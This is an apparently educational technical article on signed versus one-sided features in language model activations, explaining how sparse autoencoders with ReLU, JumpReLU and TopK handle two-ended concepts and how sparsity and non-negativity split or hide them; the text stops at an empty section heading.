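# Bidirectional features in language model representations: signed directions and what sparse codes miss

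## Directions, coefficients and sparse autoencoders

A bidirectional feature is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which both positive and negative amounts carry meaning, for example with "man" at one end and "woman" at the other. Nobody yet knows how many of a model's concepts take this form. The sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for listing what a model represents, normally allows only amounts of zero or more, so it cannot represent a two-ended direction as a single unit. Researchers can measure whether allowing negative amounts describes the same activations more compactly, but a more compact description is only weak evidence that the two signs have opposite meanings.

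A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) by way of a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token, the activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, the layers share a running activation vector, the residual stream: each layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum,

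$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention part, which moves information between tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the contribution of the part that processes each token on its own. Nothing in this sum gives any single coordinate a special role. A concept can lie along any direction in the space, spread over all the coordinates in fixed proportions, and a researcher who inspects coordinates one at a time will probably miss it.

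### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis that models store concepts as directions goes back to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier systems assigned to words. In 2013 researchers reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested that a single direction separated male words from female ones. The pattern was inconsistent even in these early embeddings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in some tests but under 30% in a larger one. The name "linear representation hypothesis" became common after 2022, when Elhage and colleagues claimed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong version of this claim covers every feature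 that a network uses, while the weak version covers only some of them.

As an equation, the hypothesis takes an activation vector $x$ to be a sum of directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha_i$, the amount of that direction in $x$:

$$x \approx \alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2 + \dots + \alpha_n d_n$$

Most of the coefficients are zero for any one token, because each token involves only a few concepts. The equation does not specify whether coefficients can be negative, and papers differ on this. Barez and colleagues let $\alpha_i$ be any real number. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, do the same and interpret the sign, which distinguishes "king" from "queen" when the context calls for a monarch. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) requires the coefficients to be nonnegative and connects that form of the hypothesis to sparse autoencoders. Garg,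 Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a real-valued function of the text and prove their main results for values between −1 and 1, but note that any bounded interval would work. These results therefore hold with or without negative values, so deciding between the two requires evidence from actual models.

Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can test a claim of this kind until it specifies a model, a place in the model, a feature and a dataset. One of their examples concerns a two-ended concept in a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (weighted sums fitted to labelled activations) distinguished black discs from white ones with an accuracy of only 62 to 75%, but distinguished "my" discs from "your" discs with 99%. The network represented a contrast between "mine" and "yours" rather than the black-white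 contrast that the researchers had first tried. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between what a probe can read from an activation and what the model uses. A probe cannot establish use, so a researcher has to intervene on the activation and observe the output.

### Three arrangements of man and woman

Suppose that a probe separates "man" from "woman" in some model. At least three arrangements would produce that result.

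(a) The model represents gender on one signed axis, with a single direction and a single coefficient. The coefficient is positive for man, negative for woman, and near zero for a token without gender.

(b) The model has two one-sided features, one for man and one for woman, whose directions happen to be opposite. Each feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. The opposition may be an accident of how the features are packed, in which case the feature opposite "man" could just as well have been one for Hebrew script.

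(c) The model has two one-sided features that do not point in opposite directions. For example, man and woman each have a direction, and the two might be at right angles. The model has no gender axis, but a researcher can make one by subtracting the average activation for texts about women from the average for texts about men. This is the contrast direction, which *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) computes in the same way for valid and invalid arguments.

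Case (c) can be pictured as a right angle, with the man tokens at the tip of one arm and the woman tokens at the tip of the other. The subtraction gives the line from tip to tip, so man tokens fall at one end of it and woman tokens at the other, just as they do in (a). A contrast direction has two ends by construction, so finding one is no evidence for a signed axis. Tokens without gender are better evidence, because in (a) they lie on the line between the two groups, while in (c) they lie off that line, at the corner where the arms meet.

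Telling (a) from (b) is harder because their activations can be identical. In (b), two features present in equal strength on the same token would cancel out, and the token would resemble one with neither feature, so the arrangement works only if the two seldom occur together. The cases differ in whether the model computes and uses one quantity or two, and in whether the two concepts are related, but geometry alone can't establish either.

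For concepts with no natural opposite, (a) is a poor candidate. The formal theory of linear representations began with contrasting pairs such as "king" and "queen". *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises later work that extends the theory to concepts without such an opposite, such as "is an animal", and represents each by a vector with a fixed length as well as a direction. Lee and colleagues also note that the theory of pairs does not extend naturally to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

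Arrangement (b) would be less of a coincidence if the space had little room to spare. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores many more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with one another. Garg and colleagues describe a linear readout for one feature as returning that feature's value plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between the readout and the other feature's direction. If at most $k$ out of $m$ features are active at once, a number of dimensions on the order of $k^2 \log m$ keeps the errors small, and they prove that no linear scheme can do much better. Because the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of $m$, a modest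 number can hold an enormous number of features. A purely linear readout still fails for one-sided features in exactly opposite directions, because a probe that returns 1 for "man" returns −1 for "woman", where the right answer is 0. Setting negative readout values to zero corrects this error as long as the two features do not occur together, and neural networks often contain such cut-offs. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are the usual sign of it, but they can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

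### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover directions and coefficients from activations alone, without labels. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that turns an activation vector into a long list of mostly zero values, one for each of its units or latents, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Their equations are close to the textbook form. The encoder computes the activation $f_i$ of latent $i$:

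$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights and $b_i$ a learned constant, the encoder bias. ReLU is the activation function: it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the decoder bias, is a constant vector that the autoencoder adds for every token. Training adjusts the weights, directions and biases to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

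$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term grows with the error in the rebuilt vector. The second grows with the total activation and so pushes latents towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to error. The second term includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower its loss by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, without becoming sparser or more accurate. Other versions fix the length of each direction at one. Penalising the number of active latents would encourage sparsity more directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent needs a nonzero gradient.

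The decoder equation has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with $f_i$ in place of $\alpha_i$, except that $f_i$ cannot be negative. In this design, only the ReLU imposes this restriction. The encoder's weighted sum can be negative, a decoder direction can point anywhere, and both biases can take either sign. The squared error does not depend on the sign of a latent as such. The sparsity penalty could also handle negative activations if it used absolute values, because it would then penalize −2 and 2 equally.

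JumpReLU and TopK, two popular replacements for ReLU, also produce non-negative coefficients. JumpReLU keeps values that reach a positive threshold and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and its original formulation also applies a ReLU. Zhu and colleagues observe that this ReLU rarely changes anything, because $k$ is small compared with the number of latents, so the $k$ largest values are typically non-negative already. They derive all three functions from a sparsity penalty combined with a non-negativity constraint, and propose a signed autoencoder that selects values by absolute size instead.

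In a model with arrangement (a), one non-negative latent can follow the gender axis towards man or towards woman, but not both. To cover both poles, the autoencoder needs a second latent with the opposite direction (sign splitting). Otherwise it loses half the axis. The decoder bias complicates this a little, because when all latents are zero, the reconstruction equals the bias rather than the origin. In principle, the bias could be at the woman end, with one latent running from there to the man end. That latent would then have to be active on every token without gender, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

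### How researchers score an autoencoder

Five measures recur in this literature. The figure for dead latents below comes from Templeton and colleagues, and the numbers in the other examples are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of active latents on a token, usually averaged over many tokens | Activations of 0, 3, 0 and 0.5 have an L0 of 2 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute activations | The same four activations have an L1 of 3.5 |
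| Dead latents | Share of latents that never or almost never activate | About 35% of the 4 million latents stayed silent over 10 million tokens |
| R-squared (variance explained) | One minus the squared rebuilding error divided by the total variance of the activations | An error equal to 35% of the variance gives an R-squared of 0.65 |
| Loss recovered | Share of the model's predictive performance that survives when the rebuilt vector replaces the original | A prediction loss of 3.0 normally, 11.0 with the activations set to zero and 3.4 with rebuilt ones gives 95% |

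All three of Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders used fewer than 300 latents on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of dead latents rose with size, from about 2% in the smallest autoencoder to 65% in the largest, so a dictionary's nominal size can overstate how many working latents it has. The cut-off for "dead" varies between studies. Barez and colleagues mention an activation rate of one token in ten thousand as a possible threshold, while Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead only if it never activated in their sample.

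These five numbers measure economy and accuracy. None of them depends on what a latent means, and L0 and L1 would stay the same if the last of the four activations in the table were −0.5. A good score also does not show that the autoencoder has found the model's own directions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training yields a sparse set of directions that fits the data, but does not establish that no other set would fit as well. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents. Separate latents for man and woman are therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents the two separately, since the ReLU would also split a single signed axis into two latents.

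### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts fit neither a signed axis nor a pair of one-sided features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Man and woman in arrangement (c) would not form an irreducible feature if the two never appeared on the same token, because the pair could then be split into two separate features.

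The days of the week are a better candidate. Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their decoder directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructs. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plot for one group showed the days in order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the same for the months. Monday has neighbours on such a circle, but no day that could be called its opposite.

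Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle. For prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activation on the day's token to the position of another day on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, against 31 for Mistral 7B, so having the circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it. The search found few other interpretable examples, and they could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

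Curved structures can also be mistaken for two-ended ones. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a research post from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows a curve in activation space along which temperature varies. One latent, labelled as cold weather and its effects, fires at one end, and another, labelled as extreme heat, fires at the other. A researcher who found only those two latents could easily mistake them for the poles of a single straight axis.

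## What sparsity penalties and non-negativity do to a signed concept

Sparsity and non-negativity can each change how a two-ended concept appears in an autoencoder's list of latents, and their effects are easy to confuse. Zhu and colleagues give a derivation for the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK functions that helps distinguish these effects, because it includes non-negativity as a separate term.

### From a penalty to an activation function

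Zhu and colleagues begin with sparse coding, a problem older than the sparse autoencoder. Take the directions $d_i$ as fixed, collect them as the columns of a matrix $D$, and look for the list of coefficients $z$ that makes the following sum as small as possible for a given activation vector $x$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - (Dz + b_{\mathrm{dec}})\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

The first term is the rebuilding error, and $R(z)$ is a penalty that is lower for sparser lists. Most such penalties have a kink or a jump at zero, where ordinary gradient descent works badly. The proximal gradient method therefore handles the two terms in turn. Each step first moves $z$ downhill on the error alone, which gives a provisional list $u$. It then replaces $u$ with the list that best trades closeness to $u$ against the penalty:

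$$\mathrm{prox}_{\lambda R}(u) = \arg\min_{v}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - u\rVert^2 + \lambda R(v)$$

Start from $z = 0$ with a step size of one. The gradient of the error term is $D^\top(Dz + b_{\mathrm{dec}} - x)$, so the downhill move from zero gives $u = D^\top(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})$, and the whole step gives

$$z = \mathrm{prox}_{\lambda R}\left(D^\top x - D^\top b_{\mathrm{dec}}\right)$$

Each entry of $u$ is the dot product of one direction with the activation vector, minus a constant. Applying a fixed function to $u$ gives the form of a sparse autoencoder's encoder. A single step solves the sparse coding problem exactly if the directions are orthonormal, but they can't be when the dictionary has more latents than dimensions. Zhu and colleagues therefore train the encoder, replacing $D$ with learned weights $W$ and $-D^\top b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ with a learned constant. The only remaining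 choice is $R$, which determines the activation function.

Three choices of $R$ give the three commonly used functions. Each choice includes the constraint $z \ge 0$, which acts as a penalty of zero if $z$ has no negative entries and infinity otherwise.

With an L1 penalty and the non-negativity constraint, the value of each latent is the $z \ge 0$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-u)^2 + \lambda z$. The derivative, $z - u + \lambda$, is zero at $z = u - \lambda$. If $u - \lambda$ is negative, the expression increases for all $z \ge 0$, so the minimum is at $z = 0$. The solution is therefore $\max(u - \lambda, 0)$, a ReLU shifted by $\lambda$, and the learned encoder bias can absorb the shift.

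Suppose instead that the penalty is the number of non-zero entries, again with the non-negativity constraint. Each latent then has two candidate values. Setting $z = 0$ adds $u^2/2$ to the objective, while setting $z = u$ adds $\lambda$ and is allowed only when $u$ is positive. Keeping the value is at least as good once $u$ reaches $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, so the result is JumpReLU with that threshold.

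TopK follows from setting $R$ to zero for a list with at most $k$ non-zero entries and no negative ones, and to infinity for any other list. Whichever $k$ entries the solution uses, the best value for each is $\max(u_i, 0)$, and the error is smallest when they are the $k$ largest entries of $u$.

In all three cases, only the constraint excludes negative values, and Zhu and colleagues included it to arrive at the functions already in use. Their derivation therefore gives no reason to think that sparsity needs non-negativity.

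### The same functions without the constraint

Without the non-negativity constraint, each penalty yields a two-sided function. The L1 penalty gives soft thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by $\lambda$ and stops at zero. The count penalty keeps any value with magnitude at least $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. The fixed budget keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitudes, a function Zhu and colleagues call AbsTopK. The table applies all six functions to $u = (3.0, -2.5, 1.0, -0.2)$, with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the first two rows (so the threshold in the second is 1) and $k = 2$ in the third.

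| Penalty | With $z \ge 0$ | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (2.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (2.5, −2.0, 0.5, 0) |
| Number of non-zero entries | (3.0, 0, 1.0, 0) | (3.0, −2.5, 1.0, 0) |
| At most two non-zero entries | (3.0, 0, 1.0, 0) | (3.0, −2.5, 0, 0) |

In the last row, both functions keep two values. TopK keeps 1.0 and discards −2.5, the second-strongest response in the list, while AbsTopK does the reverse. The squared distance between the output and $u$ is 6.29 for TopK and 1.04 for AbsTopK. Allowing negative values when the number of kept values is fixed can therefore also change which positive values are kept.

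Deleting the ReLU from an ordinary autoencoder would not produce a useful signed one, because hardly any value would be exactly zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the two-sided L1 solution becomes $z = u$, while the one-sided solution becomes the plain ReLU, whose zeros all come from the non-negativity constraint. A signed autoencoder needs another source of zeros, such as a budget or a threshold. Zhu and colleagues chose the budget and left a two-sided JumpReLU for later work. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) have since built an autoencoder with a two-sided threshold in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

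### One coefficient in two latents

Zhu and colleagues write that non-negativity discards half of the representation space. That is true of a single latent but not of a whole autoencoder, because for any coefficient $a$ and direction $d$,

$$a\,d = \max(a, 0)\,d + \max(-a, 0)\,(-d)$$

The right-hand side is $2d$ when $a$ is 2 and $2(-d)$ when $a$ is −2. Two non-negative latents with opposite decoder directions can therefore reproduce anything that one signed latent can. At most one of them is active at a time, so L0 is the same as for the signed latent. Their activations add up to $|a|$, so L1 is the same too.

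The identity extends to a complete dictionary. Take the list $u$ from the table and give every latent an opposite twin, whose encoder weights and bias have their signs reversed. The original latents have values 3.0, −2.5, 1.0 and −0.2, and their twins have −3.0, 2.5, −1.0 and 0.2. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 3.0 and 2.5, and the decoder multiplies the 2.5 by $-d_2$, so the reconstruction is the same as with AbsTopK. An AbsTopK autoencoder is in effect a TopK autoencoder with twice as many latents, each paired with its exact opposite.

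A non-negative dictionary can represent both poles of a concept without opposite pairs. In a plane, three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another sum to zero, so the negative of any one is the sum of the other two, and non-negative combinations of the three reach every point. But representing $-d_1$ as $d_2 + d_3$ takes two active latents and an L1 of 2, while an opposite latent would take one active latent and an L1 of 1. Non-negativity makes a second latent necessary for the other pole, and the sparsity penalty is lowest when that latent is the direct opposite.

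The non-negativity constraint therefore requires more latents but does not reduce accuracy. According to Wieciech and colleagues, a signed dictionary saves half a latent for every feature that belongs to an exactly opposite pair. The constraint also splits the concept between two latents that nothing in an ordinary autoencoder links, so they may sit thousands of places apart in the list and receive unrelated labels. A researcher who finds only the "man" latent and sets it to zero moves a "man" token to the neutral point of the axis. To move it to "woman", the researcher has to find and activate the other latent.

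A pair of latents is more flexible than a single signed latent because each latent has its own threshold and scale, and the two decoder directions need not be exactly opposite. A pair can therefore also fit a model in which "man" and "woman" are separate features that don't point in opposite directions, which a single signed latent cannot.

### What each code costs

A small example shows which code a sparse autoencoder is likely to learn. The numbers come from simple arithmetic, not a trained model. Let the direction $d$ have length one, and let each activation vector be $a\,d$, where $a$ is +1 on 10% of tokens, −1 on another 10% and zero on the rest. The bias is zero except in the last row. All figures are averages per token.

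| Code | Latents | L0 | L1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One signed latent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One non-negative latent for the positive side | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Decoder bias at $-d$, one non-negative latent along $d$ | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the last code, the bias solution, the latent's activation is 0 when $a$ is −1, 1 when $a$ is 0, and 2 when $a$ is +1.

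If the loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times L1, the pair has a loss of $0.2\lambda$ and the positive-only latent has a loss of $0.1 + 0.1\lambda$, so the pair's loss is lower for any $\lambda$ below 1. The bias solution has a loss of $\lambda$, five times that of the pair. An autoencoder with enough latents should therefore split the axis into an opposite pair. With only one latent for the axis, it can either lose a pole or use the bias. The bias solution has the lower loss only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.11, and it produces a dense latent, active on 90% of tokens.

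How common the second pole is also matters. If it occurred on one token in ten thousand, leaving it out would add only 0.0001 to the mean squared error, and almost any other feature would be a better use of the latent. Non-negativity can therefore cause a dictionary with a limited number of latents to omit one pole of an axis altogether. A signed latent that represents the common pole can also represent the rare one, so the rare pole doesn't need its own latent.

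### An axis that is always present

The bias solution incurs a large sparsity penalty in this example because most tokens are in the middle of the axis. Suppose instead that $a$ is +1 on 10% of tokens and −1 on the other 90%. Formality might behave like this in a collection of mostly formal documents.

An opposite pair with the bias at zero now has one latent active on every token, so L0 and L1 are both 1. If the bias moves to $-d$, a single latent along $d$ can replace the pair. It is inactive on the 90% of tokens at the common end and has an activation of 2 on the rest, so L0 falls to 0.1 and L1 to 0.2, still with no error. The bias solution now has a much lower sparsity penalty than the pair.

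A researcher who examined this autoencoder would find a latent that is usually zero and activates on informal text. It would look exactly like a one-sided feature for informality, although the model has a signed axis with formality at the other end. The decoder bias encodes the formal end, but it has no label or list of examples. Many axes could be hidden this way, because the bias is a single vector that can hold the sum of their more common ends.

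Signed latents do not solve this problem. A signed autoencoder can use the same bias, and its latent would then never be negative, so a researcher who counted latents with activations of both signs would miss the axis. A researcher could also mistake a one-sided feature for an axis, because the two would look identical. Measuring the model's activations from a different zero point would not distinguish them either, because whether the common end is a value in its own right or just the absence of the other end depends on what later layers do with it.

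If the positive end occurs on a share $q$ of tokens and the negative end on all the others, the bias solution has an L0 of $q$ and an L1 of $2q$, while the pair has 1 for both. At $q = 0.5$ the two codes tie on L1, but the bias solution still has half the L0. The bias could then be at either end equally well, so two training runs on the same data might learn latents for opposite ends.

### Where sparsity alone is the cause

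In the always-present case, sparsity hides one end of the axis whether or not negative activations are allowed. Sparsity can also split an axis that a signed latent could have represented. Suppose a model has two perpendicular unit vectors, $e$ for "person" and $d$ for gender. Its activation vector is $e + d$ for a man, $e - d$ for a woman and zero for anything else.

The code that matches the model has one latent for $e$ and one signed latent for $d$. Both are active on every token about a person, so L0 and L1 are both 2 on those tokens. A second code has latents along $e + d$ and $e - d$. Only one is active at a time, and its activation is the length of the vector, so L0 is 1 and L1 is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both codes use two latents and rebuild the vector exactly, but the second is sparser. Its two directions are orthogonal, since $(e + d)\cdot(e - d) = 1 - 1 = 0$.

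The sparser code thus represents man and woman as two separate one-sided features, even though the model has a person feature and a signed gender axis. Allowing negative activations would not change this, because the sparser code does not use them. Dictionary size limits this effect. If a person has three two-valued attributes, the combined code needs eight latents, one for each combination, while separate axes need only four, including one for "person". With ten attributes, the combined code needs 1,024 latents and separate axes need 11.

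Training a signed autoencoder of similar sparsity would help test whether non-negativity or sparsity splits a concept into two latents. The signed autoencoder should be able to merge them into one if non-negativity is responsible, but they should remain separate if sparsity is.

### Dense and graded axes

The examples so far have used coefficients with two or three possible values. A model might also represent a continuous quantity, such as the formality of a text, that has some value on every token. Let $a$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1. A signed latent and an opposite pair both have an average L0 of 1 and an average L1 of 0.5. Moving the bias to $-d$ no longer helps, because it raises the average L1 to 1 and leaves L0 at 1. It helped in the earlier examples only because most tokens shared a single value.

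A threshold can make the latent less dense, but it sets everything between mildly formal and mildly informal to zero. With a two-sided threshold of 0.4, the latent is active on 60% of tokens, and the code loses about 6% of the variance. If the code allows only $k$ active latents per token, a dense axis uses one of them on every token where it is selected, which leaves fewer for features specific to the text. These effects occur whether or not the latents can be negative.

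Dense coefficients cause a deeper problem when they follow a Gaussian distribution. Sparse coding can find a direction because most of its coefficients are zero. Suppose two perpendicular axes have independent coefficients, each +1 or −1 with probability 0.1 each and zero otherwise. With signed latents along these true axes, the average L0 and L1 are both 0.4. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, a token that lies on one true axis activates both latents, and the average L0 rises to 0.68 and L1 to about 0.51. Training to reduce either penalty therefore favors the true axes.

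If both axes have independent Gaussian coefficients with the same variance, the activation vectors form a round cloud, and any rotated pair of perpendicular axes has coefficients with the same distribution. L0, L1 and the error are then the same for every such pair, so the loss contains no information about which pair the model uses. If the variances differ, the cloud is longer in one direction, and among perpendicular pairs, L1 is lowest for the axes along the cloud's longest and shortest dimensions. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, finds the same axes. They match the model's concepts only if those concepts happen to be uncorrelated and perpendicular.

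In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, the 1996 paper on images that established sparse coding, Olshausen and Field regard principal component analysis as suitable for data that resemble a Gaussian cloud. They turned to sparse coding because they had good reason to think that natural scenes are far from Gaussian.

A sparse autoencoder with many latents would still learn a code for the round cloud, but the directions of its latents would be arbitrary. Every point would be within 22.5 degrees of one of eight non-negative latents spaced 45 degrees apart. If only the nearest latent were active, the code would have an L0 of 1 and lose about 5% of the variance. Rotating all eight by ten degrees would change neither score, but it would change every direction a researcher might try to label. Four signed latents would achieve the same scores, but they would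 be no more meaningful than the eight.

### Signed and non-negative codes before language models

Sparse coding began with signed coefficients. Olshausen and Field described small patches of photographs as sums of basis functions, the counterparts of decoder directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. They tried three sparsity penalties on a coefficient $a$, $-e^{-a^2}$, $\log(1 + a^2)$ and $|a|$, all of which have the same value at $a$ and $-a$. The paper does not discuss the sign, but its equations allow either one, so a basis function for a light bar on a dark background can also represent a dark bar on a light background, with a negative coefficient.

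Olshausen and Field tested the method without a constraint on sign, first on artificial images with a known structure. In one test, each pixel had an independent value from a sharply peaked distribution symmetric around zero, and the method recovered the individual pixels as its basis functions. They then trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes. Most of the functions became small, oriented patterns similar to those that activate cells in the visual cortex of mammals.

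Non-negative codes came from another line of research, non-negative matrix factorisation, which became prominent in 1999. It approximates a table of data, such as the pixel values of many photographs, as the product of two tables with no negative entries. Hoyer reports in *Non-Negative Sparse Coding* that this method had learned recognisable parts of faces, such as lips, noses and eyes, while principal component analysis had learned patterns that covered the whole face. He gives the intuition that combining features is unlike assembling a whole from its parts if the features can "cancel each other out" by subtraction.

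In 2002 Hoyer added a sparsity penalty to this factorisation and tested the combination on three-by-three-pixel images built from ten features: six single bars and four double bars. His method recovered all ten. Without the penalty, factorisation found the six single bars when it had six components, but missed some of them when it had ten. A double bar is the sum of two single bars, so six components already rebuild every image perfectly, and non-negativity alone does not favour learning more. The sparsity penalty does, because a double bar with its own component needs one active component instead of two.

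This experiment separates the effects of non-negativity and sparsity, because both methods were non-negative but only the sparse one produced the combined features. Those features were correct here because Hoyer had built the images from them. In the example of gender and personhood, combining features to lower the sparsity penalty gives the wrong answer, because a sparse code joins features that occur together whether or not they form a unit in the process that generated the data.

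### The case for non-negative coefficients

Autoencoders provide some further support for Hoyer's argument about parts. Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2015), in *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 196 hidden units on images of handwritten digits and added a penalty on negative weights. After training, the units resembled strokes and dots. The reconstruction error was 1.88, against 7.50 for a standard sparse autoencoder without this penalty and 2.81 for non-negative matrix factorisation. But the penalty constrained the weights rather than the values of the hidden units, which were already limited to between 0 and 1 in both autoencoders. The standard sparse autoencoder also penalised large weights of either sign, whereas the new one penalised only negative weights, so part of the improvement may come from leaving positive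 weights unpenalised.

This evidence is hard to transfer to language models. Hoyer's definition requires the data, features and coefficients to be non-negative. Pixel brightness is naturally non-negative, but in a standard sparse autoencoder for a language model, only the coefficients are, so latents can still cancel each other. For example, an activation of 2 on a latent with direction $d$ and an activation of 1 on a latent with direction $-d$ add up to $d$. The non-negativity constraint allows this waste, though sparsity discourages it.

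A more practical argument for non-negativity is that it makes latents easier to label. To interpret a non-negative latent, a researcher reads the texts on which it is most active and looks for one theme. A signed latent has two sets of texts to read, one for each sign. If most concepts are either present or absent, the second set will often be empty or unrelated to the first, and a label for the whole latent will be misleading. The strength of this argument depends on how common one-sided features are.

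In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) fitted a sparse code to 300-dimensional word vectors trained on three billion tokens of Wikipedia. Their dictionary had about 2,000 directions, or atoms, and each word could use at most five. The word "tie", for example, used separate atoms whose nearest words related to clothing, drawn matches and electrical wiring. The method allowed negative coefficients, but most came out non-negative. They suggest this is because the topics under discussion when a word appears explain its use better than the topics that are not.

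Their theory gives a reason to expect this for words with several senses. Under its assumptions, the vector of such a word is approximately a weighted average of the vectors for its senses, where each weight is the share of occurrences with that sense. A share cannot be negative, and a sense such as clothing has no natural opposite for a negative coefficient to represent.

The observation is therefore evidence for one-sided features, but mainly for topics and word senses. Arora and colleagues do not say what proportion "most" was, and 5% negative coefficients would support a different conclusion from 40%. They also do not say whether the negative coefficients were spread evenly or concentrated in a few atoms, which matters because a few signed axes among 2,000 atoms would barely affect the overall proportion.

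They also excluded about 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning, because these either contributed to a large number of words or had no words close to them. A graded axis that applied to most of the vocabulary would contribute to a large number of words, so it could have been among the excluded atoms.

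## Small networks in which the features are known

The true features of a language model are unknown, so nobody can check directly which of them share a line in its activations. In a small network trained on artificial data, the researcher chooses the features and can see which direction represents each one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used such networks to study how many features fit into a few dimensions, and found that features often end up in pairs that point in opposite directions.

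### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1, so every feature is one-sided by design. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions $m$ by computing $h = Wx$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. The equation resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but here the narrow middle layer $h$ stands for a language model's activation vector.

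Without the ReLU, the network gives the $m$ most important features directions at right angles and drops the rest. It does the same with the ReLU if the features are dense, but as sparsity rises, it stores more than $m$ features, starting with the less important ones, and at first places them in opposite pairs. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features when the features were dense, four at 80% sparsity, as two opposite pairs, and all five at 90%, as a pentagon.

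The ReLU explains why opposite pairs come first. Suppose only feature $i$ is active, with a value of 1. The output for another feature $j$ should be zero, but before the ReLU it is $W_j \cdot W_i + b_j$. With no bias, any overlap between the two directions would cause an error without the ReLU, but the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so only a positive overlap does. The network can therefore represent features that occur one at a time without error if every two directions are at least 90 degrees apart. At most $2m$ directions can meet this condition in $m$ dimensions, and reaching $2m$ requires $m$ opposite pairs at right angles to one another. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so each feature also raises the output for its neighbours, and the network needs a negative bias to suppress this.

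Opposite pairs also appeared in larger networks. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity levels, because the features had formed opposite pairs. The pairs can disappear at very high sparsity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions. With 160 features and 99% sparsity, each feature overlapped slightly with very many others and had no single partner.

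### Two features on one line

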